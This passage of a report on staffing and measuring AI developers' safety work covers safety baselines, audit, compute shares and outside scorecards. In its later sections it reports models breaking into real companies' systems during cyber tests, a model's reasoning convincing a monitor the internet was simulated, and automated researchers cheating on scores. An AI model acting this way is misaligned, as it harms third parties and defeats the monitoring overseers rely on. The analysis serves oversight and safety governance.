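To report a cut to its safety work accurately, an AI developer would need its own version of the nuclear baseline. It could start with the claims it makes about its models and list the work that keeps each claim true. The claims in current safety cases, frameworks and laws depend on roughly eight functions:

| Function | Claim it supports | Skills needed | Authority needed | Sign of its loss |
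| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-capability testing | The model is below a dangerous threshold | Drawing out a model's full ability; expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biology | Access to the final model, with enough time before release | Testing stops at the launch date, while scores are still rising |
| Alignment testing | The model does not covertly pursue aims of its own | Designing experiments for models that may recognize a test | Access to the model's internal workings and training records | The same failures return in each new model |
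| Safeguards against misuse | Users cannot get dangerous help from the model | Attacking and repairing safeguards | Power to hold back a feature without tested safeguards | Known jailbreaks work for longer |
| Monitoring of deployed and internal models | The developer would notice a new attack, or a model exceeding its instructions | Analysing logs and investigating alerts | Access to logs from every product and internal use | Alerts wait longer for a person to read them |
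| Security | Nobody can steal the model, and it cannot escape | Cyber defence and control of access | Power to refuse access, even to senior staff | Exceptions to the access rules pile up |
| Incident response | The developer can contain harm quickly | Technical diagnosis and legal reporting | Power to restrict a model at any hour | A drill overruns its time limit |
| Independent challenge | Someone with no stake in the release has checked the argument | Enough technical skill to repeat a test | A direct line to the board | Reviews arrive after the decision |
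| Authority to stop training or release | The developer will act on bad results | Ability to weigh uncertain evidence | Power to stop work without the consent of those who gain from a launch | Staff disagree about who can stop a release |

A small developer can give several of these functions to one person, but whoever runs the capability tests should not also be the person who independently challenges them. The person with authority to stop a release needs a deputy who can use that authority when they are ill or travelling.

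Some staffing needs follow from legal deadlines. The EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives a developer two days to report a model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that learns of such a disruption on Friday evening must report it by Sunday evening. Keeping one person on duty at all times means covering 8,760 hours a year, which takes seven people at 1,350 working hours each, the figure in the earlier nuclear example. An on-call rota would need fewer people but respond more slowly.

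### Three lines of defence and internal audit

A list of functions leaves open who should be responsible for them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model that banks and many other companies use to divide up risk management. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks, because they are closest to them. Risk, legal and compliance staff advise and challenge the first group. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check the work of both groups and report to the board. Schuett would usually make one executive ultimately responsible for managing AI risk, since splitting the job can dilute responsibility.

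The model is popular, but there is little evidence for it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though their perceptions may not reflect an actual fall. Critics warn that several layers of oversight can create a false sense of security, partly because risk staff may see only what product teams choose to show them.

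Having three lines of defence also does not guarantee that a company keeps its technical safety work. Schuett advises against giving the job of advising and challenging product teams to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A developer could therefore fill every position in the model and still close its alignment testing team.

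Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes a more specific case for auditors. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A head of audit can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. At an AI developer, auditors could examine which capabilities the evaluators decided not to test. They could also attend discussions of the results, since the people who build a model often evaluate it too and have reason to play down bad news. Auditors could use interviews and documents to check whether staff followed the purpose of the safety framework or only met its formal requirements.

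Judging by public information, no frontier developer had such a function when Schuett wrote, although Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, had general internal auditors. The EU code now lists an audit head among the arrangements that count as a sufficient division of responsibility.

Schuett acknowledges that auditors would slow decisions down, managers might capture them, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett also recommends giving auditors more staff or time when a company restructures, which is sensible because a reorganization creates extra work for them just as their previous findings become less reliable. The developer should also treat the audit team as part of its baseline. Otherwise, managers could weaken the team's ability to challenge them independently in the same reorganization it was supposed to check.

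### Proposals for a fixed share of money or computing power

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio and colleagues, calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that without progress on unsolved technical problems, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind less cautious competitors. They describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on making models more capable, so the figure seems to be based on the priority they think this work deserves rather than on an estimate of how much work the problems require.

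In 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Under its example figures, the US government would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Because most research mixes safety and capabilities, a regulator would struggle to tell them apart, so developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A developer that used its safety share for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

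The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if developers effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the floor once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress. It admits that strict publication rules could make the research less useful, because developers would avoid running experiments on code they wanted to keep secret. It developed these proposals in about a week and presents them as tentative.

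*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around the group's scenario. The modeled developer starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, cuts that chance to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Early safety research helps because its findings reduce every later risk.

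As Gan makes clear, these results depend on the assumed risks. They also assume that safety research progresses according to its share of computing power, not the total amount. The 5% is only the model's starting point, so it is not evidence for a 5% minimum. None of these proposals includes data showing that a developer at 25% is safer than one at 15%. The proposals also mainly concern research, and a developer could devote a quarter of its computing power to alignment experiments and still have nobody reading its monitoring alerts at night.

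### An illustrative testing team

For recurring work such as testing, a developer can calculate the minimum number of staff from its workload. In an invented example, a developer releases four models a year, evenly spaced, and each needs 60 person-weeks of testing in the ten weeks before release. Six people must be at work throughout those ten weeks. If leave, training and sickness again take up a quarter of their time, the developer needs 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 testers.

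An annual budget would give a lower answer. The year's work is 4 × 60 = 240 person-weeks, and each tester provides 52 × 0.75 = 39, so the developer seems to need 240 ÷ 39 = 6.2 people, or seven after rounding up. But seven testers can supply only 52.5 person-weeks in a ten-week testing period, which is 7.5 too few. Overlapping releases widen the gap:

| Releases in a year | Most models in testing at once | Team size from the annual average | Team size needed at the busiest time |
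| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four, evenly spaced | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Four, two of them at the same time | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| Eight, evenly spaced | 2 | 13 | 16 |
| Eight, three of them at the same time | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Doubling the release rate to eight a year leaves 6.5 weeks between releases, so each ten-week testing period overlaps with the next and the team has to grow from eight to 16. Thirteen people would be enough if they could test one model at a time and finish each in 6.5 weeks, but the developer would have to stop changing each model early enough to allow this. In practice, testing can take much longer than ten weeks. According to Schuett, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4. A longer period allows more flexible scheduling but makes overlaps more likely.

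If the developer doubles its releases but keeps eight testers, the testers can provide 312 person-weeks a year, or 39 per model. Each model then gets 35% less testing, although nobody has left and the organization chart is the same. ONR warns licensees about this problem and expects them to have a way of noticing when demand grows faster than staffing. An AI developer that reassessed its safety claims only after departures would miss this reduction in testing, so a planned increase in releases should also trigger a reassessment.

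### Why an AI baseline is harder to write

Schuett points out that nuclear licensees know far more about their hazards than AI developers, who may discover some of a model's capabilities only after its release. If a developer based its staffing only on known threats, its testers would have no time to look for new ones. It should therefore reserve some of their hours for open-ended investigation, even though it has no good way to calculate how many.

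Safety work also grows as models become more capable. A model that can help with serious cyberattacks needs stronger safeguards and closer monitoring than one that cannot. A developer could therefore set a separate baseline for each capability threshold in its framework. IFP, a US think tank, similarly proposes that if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources from the risky work towards safer research or wider use of existing AI. But hiring and training specialists takes months, so a developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold will probably be understaffed when the risk first appears.

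Job titles and team names don't reliably show who does safety work. When Schuett compared developers, OpenAI's Preparedness team handled only catastrophic risks from frontier models, while Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. Someone who builds safeguards might belong to a product department, so a baseline should count the hours people spend on each safety function, whatever their title or department.

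### Headcount, spending or named owners

A fixed headcount, such as 50 safety staff, is the easiest minimum to check but also the easiest to evade, because a developer could meet it by moving product engineers into a department called "safety". The number would also soon be out of date if the developer released models more often.

A share of spending at least grows with the company. In Gan's scenario, total computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share does too. But the developer can relabel capability research as safety research, or calculate the share from a convenient total. The vague terms of OpenAI's 20% pledge caused this kind of problem. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would discourage relabelling in research, but it would not work for security or monitoring, because publishing the details could help attackers.

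A list of functions with named owners is the hardest kind to satisfy just by changing job titles, because someone must do the work, such as testing models or taking them offline. A reviewer can ask the owner of incident response to run a drill, or the owner of testing to produce and explain the latest results. The AI Futures Project gives a similar example, in which a particular person must respond to evidence of misaligned behaviour and can withdraw internal models that seem too risky. The names can stay in a confidential record.

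A named owner can still lack time or authority, so each entry should also state the hours the function needs, the hours available, the owner's authority and a deputy. The developer can calculate the hours needed for testing, monitoring and incident response from their workload, but not those for research on controlling future models, because nobody knows how much work that problem will take. For that research, a clearly defined share of computing power is probably a better minimum than a number of hours.

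## Measuring safety capacity from outside the company

A developer with a good baseline would know how many hours of qualified staff time each safety function needs and how many it gets. Outsiders have to estimate the developer's safety capacity from public information. Besides staff numbers, this capacity includes the skills, authority, time, money and computing power that the developer can bring to safety work.

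### Counting departures

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. Fortune named ten of those who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, so outsiders could check most of the roughly 14 departures. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whose work Kokotajlo counted as AGI safety.

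To see whether ordinary turnover could explain the losses, suppose that 15% of staff normally leave in a year and that the 14 left over eight months. Each person then has a 1 − 0.85^(8/12) = 10.3% chance of leaving in that time, so we would expect about three departures from a group of 30. If people decide independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance of 14 or more:

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.103^k × 0.897^(30−k), summed from k = 14 to 30

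This comes to about 1 in 2.4 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed turnover rate:

| Assumed annual turnover | Expected departures in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 3.1 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 30% | 6.3 | 1 in 620 |
| 50% | 11.1 | 18% |

These odds make the departures look more surprising than they were, because colleagues often leave together, especially after their manager resigns. If the 30 people had decided in pairs whether to leave, the chance of at least seven of the 15 pairs leaving at 15% turnover would be about 1 in 2,700. People also tend to do this calculation only for teams already in the news, and among hundreds of teams a few will lose many people by chance. Even so, 15% turnover is a poor explanation for what Kokotajlo described.

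But the calculation only measures turnover. If OpenAI had immediately hired 14 equally good researchers, turnover would have been just as high, but capacity would have stayed the same. The company could also have lost the capacity with no turnover at all, if managers had moved all 30 researchers to product work. Kokotajlo told Fortune that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

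### Profiles, papers and job advertisements

Outsiders could also count the people whose professional profiles mention a safety team, and repeat the count every few months. This would work for many companies at once, without relying on a former employee's memory. But some people update their profiles late, and others give a vague title such as "member of technical staff".

Author lists are better evidence of skill. A researcher could take everyone who wrote a company's alignment papers in one year and check how many still publish from there two years later. The results would lag behind staff changes, since papers usually appear months after the work. Someone who stops publishing may also have moved to confidential testing within the company.

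A fall in the share of a company's papers that concern safety doesn't necessarily mean it published fewer safety papers. If it publishes 20 safety papers out of 100 one year and 20 out of 200 the next, the share halves. A fall in the number of safety papers is also ambiguous, because it could mean that staff are doing less safety research or that they have less permission to publish it. Kokotajlo, for example, described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks.

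A job advertisement suggests that a company has funded a post but not yet filled it. The post could be new, or the last holder could have resigned. An advertisement for a senior safety post that stays up for a year is more informative, because the company may have had no qualified person in charge of the work for that long. But someone may be covering the job, or the company may have forgotten to remove the advertisement.

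### What companies disclose

The simplest method is to ask the companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent nine AI companies a survey asking roughly how many full-time technical staff were on each safety research team. Five companies returned it, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

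The institute also asked about emergency response. Z.ai ticked all five elements on the form, including a live drill in the past year and a 24/7 duty roster. OpenAI described its arrangements in its own words, and Anthropic linked to its policies. Counting ticks would put Z.ai ahead of both, but the institute's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for governance. They could not check its answers, because the institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

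### Scorecards

For the July 2026 index, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and not all of them graded every domain.

No indicator in the index measures the number of safety staff or their workload. Three of the four indicators under "Governance and Accountability" concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. The "risk governance" indicator, in a separate domain on safety frameworks, covers who is responsible for risks and whether anyone independent oversees them. The index also tracks published safety research, a measure with the weaknesses described above.

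SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, rates only the text of published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The governance criteria cover topics such as risk owners, internal audit and board oversight. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practice found under each criterion would score 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

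The two organizations' governance ratings differ considerably:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, governance and accountability (July 2026) | SaferAI, risk governance (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | F | 16% |

xAI fails on the institute's scale but comes out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on SaferAI's. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since one rating mostly reflects whistleblowing and legal structure and the other reflects promises about risk management. Neither rating reveals which company has more people testing its models.

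SaferAI's criterion for an executive risk officer probably comes closest to measuring staffing. Anthropic scored 75%, the highest of the 12, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". But Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and they could not check whether the officer secured enough resources. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance with 38%.

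The scorecards also overlap. The institute's own panel decides its grades, but it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the safety frameworks domain. If both organizations criticize the same framework, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

Changes in grades are also hard to interpret. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic an A- for governance, OpenAI a C- and Google DeepMind a D. A year later, Anthropic's grade was lower and the other two were higher, but the panel had changed slightly and companies had revised their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found four leading developers had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. A company can weaken a commitment without losing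 any staff, so a lower grade does not show that its safety capacity fell.

### Signs that come before an incident

Incident counts are a lagging indicator and, like accident rates in the nuclear industry, usually change too late to help. They also include only the incidents that someone notices, so a developer that cut its monitoring team might report fewer incidents the following year because it was missing more of them.

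Leading indicators, such as the time allowed for testing, can give a warning while there is still time to act. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. The amount of testing also depends on the number of testers. Nine days with 40 testers would be 360 person-days, while 30 days with five testers would be only 150. A developer should therefore publish both the length of the test period and the number of testers. Extra people can't always make up for a short test period, because some tests have to wait for the results of others.

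Developers could publish several such indicators without revealing anything about individual employees:

| Leading indicator | What a worse figure may mean | A form that protects individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacancies in key roles | Safety work has no qualified owner | Total months of vacancy across all safety functions, each quarter |
| Test time per release | Testers stopped before they had drawn out the model's full ability | Days and person-days for each model |
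| Overdue safety actions | Known weaknesses remain | Number overdue and their average delay |
| Tests cut short or skipped | The safety argument relies on incomplete evidence | Planned and completed tests, grouped by type of risk |

A developer can publish only the company total for vacancies to avoid identifying someone who was the only person in a function. The other three indicators concern work rather than people, but a developer may need to withhold details of an overdue security repair until it is finished.

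Companies already disclose some of this information. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the safety tests and the release, and that the model card summary had not mentioned them. Anthropic and Meta described their safety frameworks as "substantially implemented". In its survey, the institute asked which elements were still missing and when they would be ready, but the two companies' published answers do not list any. A dated list would have let outsiders track overdue safety actions.

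None of these figures is useful without a comparison. Ten overdue actions could be a poor result for a small developer but a good one for a company with thousands of actions to complete. To tell whether a company's safety capacity was falling, outsiders would need several quarters of its data, calculated the same way each time.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider with access to internal records could check much of this directly. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. By early October, neither company appeared to have published what its evaluators would be allowed to see, so it was unclear whether that would include staffing information.

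Existing arrangements with outside testers mainly concern models. OpenAI told the institute that its external testers could make more queries than ordinary customers, up to a limit. It reviewed what they wanted to publish about the period before a release and had the final say over what went into its own system cards. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's own conclusions, but none of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

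Such a promise would matter even more for staffing. A company can respond to a bad test result by fixing the model and announcing the improvement, but a report that nobody qualified is monitoring the model is a criticism of the company's managers. Embedded evaluators would need to see staff rotas, test plans and results, and requests to delay a release. To protect employees' privacy, they could publish only whether each safety function had enough hours from qualified staff.

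### Relabelled staff and teams without authority

A developer can relabel product staff to inflate a published safety headcount as easily as to meet a required minimum. If a developer with 40 safety staff moves 20 product engineers into its safety department, where they keep building the same products, its safety headcount rises by half and staff profiles soon match the new figure.

In its survey, the institute asks companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and to count each person only once. This offers some protection, but companies still classify their own staff. A better check is to compare headcount with the hours spent on each safety function and the person-days of testing per release. If the department grew by half while both of those stayed the same, the new staff are probably doing other work.

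Embedded evaluators could confirm this by asking a random sample of staff to show their recent work. A sample of ten from the 60 people would have about a 1% chance of missing all 20 relabelled engineers. The evaluators should look at the work before drawing conclusions, since an engineer in a product team may have been building safeguards all along.

A company could also keep its safety team but remove the team's authority. The number of staff, papers and vacancies might stay the same, so most of the methods above would not detect the change, and a scorecard might not either. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, while the institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override that group. Stelling and colleagues were scoring the framework's description of an advisory committee, whereas the institute was concerned with who makes the final decision.

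To detect whether a safety team has lost authority, outsiders would need to know who can overrule it and how often that happens. A developer could publish how many times safety staff asked for a delay, further tests or a restriction, and how many of these requests managers accepted. A year with no refusals could mean that managers always listened or that staff had stopped asking. Records of tests cut short would help show which. Suppose tests planned for six weeks repeatedly end after two because of a launch date, and nobody has asked for a delay. Evaluators should then interview the testers in confidence about what they think would happen if they asked for one.

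## Safety work done by contractors or by AI systems

Outside firms run some of a developer's safety tests, and AI models do a growing share of its research. A reviewer can use the nuclear industry's intelligent-customer test to check whether the developer still controls this work. To pass, the company must be able to specify, supervise, judge and take responsibility for safety work that it does not do itself. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists decisions about contractors among the direct contributors to the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

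### Outside tests that reached real companies

Developers hire outside firms to measure how well a model can hack. One of these firms, Irregular, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organizations' systems during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers blamed a misconfiguration, and Irregular stressed that no model had broken out of a sealed environment.

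The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular provided the environments, and Anthropic's prompt told the model it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known the machines were online. Either could have caught the error by testing the connection beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the transcripts more carefully. Anthropic did not say which company was supposed to test the connection, and this may have been unclear at the time.

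Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations that day, searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure.

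Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what happens in a hacking test as suspicious. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. This one contractor's mistake affected several developers' safety tests.

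### Which abilities failed

All four of Anthropic's incidents began with an open internet connection, but they arguably exposed different weaknesses in how it managed the work:

| Incident | Found | Ability that failed most clearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | August | Setting standards: the model apparently had no working way to stop |
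| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | July | Specifying: the prompt did not state which systems were off limits |
| Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | July | Supervising: no live monitor ended the run |
| An internal research model could not reach its target and broke into another company's application | July | Setting standards: apparently nobody had confirmed that the exercise was solvable |

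Anthropic failed to judge the finished work properly in every case, since it had the transcripts but did not notice the attacks. It did better at taking responsibility for the result, writing that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Meta and OpenAI probably had similar gaps in specifying or checking the environment, since they also blamed a misconfiguration.

A correct configuration would not prevent every incident of this kind. According to ComplexDiscovery, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests and reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. The institute lacked a reliable way to keep the models within the exercise.

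Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for the firms that run them. By default, these firms must keep the environment offline and verify this before every evaluation. They must also tell the model what is out of bounds, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor each run live. Irregular promised to document each test's assumptions more clearly, and it set up a team to challenge its own assumptions. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

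These rules fill most of the gaps in the table, but they are still commitments by contractors. British Energy also had suitable preconditions on paper, but its managers relaxed them. Anthropic needs people who check an evaluator's environment themselves, particularly when a test has to finish within three days. It has had trouble with controls on contractors' work before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

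### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure for August was 26%, up from under 1% in February, all of it under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, a weakness discussed below. Surveying staff instead would have its own problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. The index also covers research of all kinds, so it can't show how much safety work Claude leads.

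There is more detailed evidence on one kind of safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether Claude could find ways to train known faults out of other models. They chose ten:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
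- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a literature survey, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, submitted the result for scoring and studied the others' results before trying again. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

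The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary mean of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%.

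According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is closer to the situation developers care about, in which a model helps align its successor, but the experiment covers only the same ten faults.

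### The comparison with 28 human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in computing, and the people were paid $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. On deception, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human methods, but the 20% is an average over six people. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

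Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, checked for damage only to mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, and did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, though no reported method came from these attempts. The paper's current, narrower title fits the evidence better than the title of an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

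### What staff must understand to accept the work

In this study, people still specified the work by choosing the faults and the benchmarks. Models did most of the supervising. Judging the result was fairly easy because the hidden benchmark measured it independently of anyone's opinion of the method.

A developer that wanted to use one of these methods would need staff who knew more than its score. They would have to know whether the benchmarks represent the fault as it appears in real use, how many attempts it took to produce the winning result, and what else the training might have changed. The short papers help because the automated researchers had to write them before seeing any results and could not invent an explanation afterwards, but someone still has to be able to read them critically.

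Much safety research has no hidden benchmark to check results against. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on tasks where success is hard to define and human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a new model. They argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments on such tasks, even without trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be those people don't notice. Models also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an automated researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is being tested.

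Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, points out that engineers learn how a system could fail partly by writing its safety case, so a company that automates the writing may get a safety case without its engineers gaining that understanding. When Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini to look for doubts about an existing safety argument, they produced useful lists. The lists included the general type of doubt that Bloomfield considered most important but not the specific doubt, and it took an expert to notice the omission.

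### Errors shared by the worker and the checker

Checking one model's work with another is inexpensive, but much less useful if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs contain a serious error. A checker that misses 10% of errors at random lets 10 through, and a second checker with the same error rate but independent mistakes reduces this to one. Now suppose the checkers are copies of the original model and all miss the same 40 errors. The first copy lets through those 40 plus a random 10% of the other 60, for a total of 46. Adding the second copy reduces the total only to about 41.

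Nobody knows how large the shared blind spot is in practice, but Anthropic's incidents provide an example. The company tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught the three incidents it reported in July. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the internet was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. People at Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when they accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this view despite considerable evidence against it, and regretted relying on what Claude said it believed.

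Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to do the research, approve the code and look for cheating. The hidden benchmark limited how much a shared error could distort the main results, but it did not do the same for the 2.4% cheating rate, which counts only the cheating that Opus 4.8 could recognize in its own copies.

Using a different company's model would help, though perhaps not much, since Bloomfield warns that models trained on similar data are not independent. A different kind of check may be better, such as a program that blocks any connection to an outside address. The program doesn't read the model's reasoning, so the reasoning can't change what it blocks.

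### Capacity and skill

The argument for automating safety work is that it is growing faster than developers can hire people to do it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that it was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. In Anthropic's widest search for further incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had picked out. At 15 minutes per transcript and 1,350 working hours a year, human reviewers would have needed about 1,700 person-years.

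Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

The argument against delegating safety work is that people who stop doing it gradually lose the ability to judge it. Bloomfield found that using a model to look for doubts could displace actual thinking and was "somewhat addictive". This is one expert's experience, and neither side has data on how quickly safety researchers lose their skills. But a loss of skill would be hard to see from output, which could keep rising while fewer people could tell whether it was any good.

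The case for automating safety work is strongest when a test that the model can't influence shows whether the work succeeded. If experts must judge whether to accept the work, a developer should expand automation only as fast as its staff can check the results.

### Replacing ten reviewers with two people and a model

Suppose a developer has ten people who read transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour. Each spends 30 hours a week on this, at 15 minutes per transcript, so together they read 1,200 a week. The developer wants to replace them with two people and a model that reads 20,000 transcripts a week and flags 2% of them for human review.

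Moving the work and much of the judgement from people to a model is still an organizational change, even though output would rise more than sixteenfold. Under ONR's approach, the model's expected accuracy would count as a planned safeguard, so it could not lower the change's category. Cutting a safety team by 80% would be at least a Category 2 change, and ONR might treat it like the large-scale outsourcing of a safety function, which is Category 1.

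The assessment would soon find that two people are too few. They have 60 hours, enough for 240 of the 400 flagged transcripts, and no time to look for problems the model missed. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain such a problem, reviewers need to read about 300 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

| What the reviewers do each week | Transcripts read | Hours | People needed |
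| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the flagged transcripts only | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Also sample 50 others, for a 95% chance of seeing a missed problem within six weeks | 450 | 112.5 | 4 |
| Also sample 300 others, for the same chance within one week | 700 | 175 | 6 |
| The same, but reviewers recognize only half the problems they see | 1,000 | 250 | 9 |

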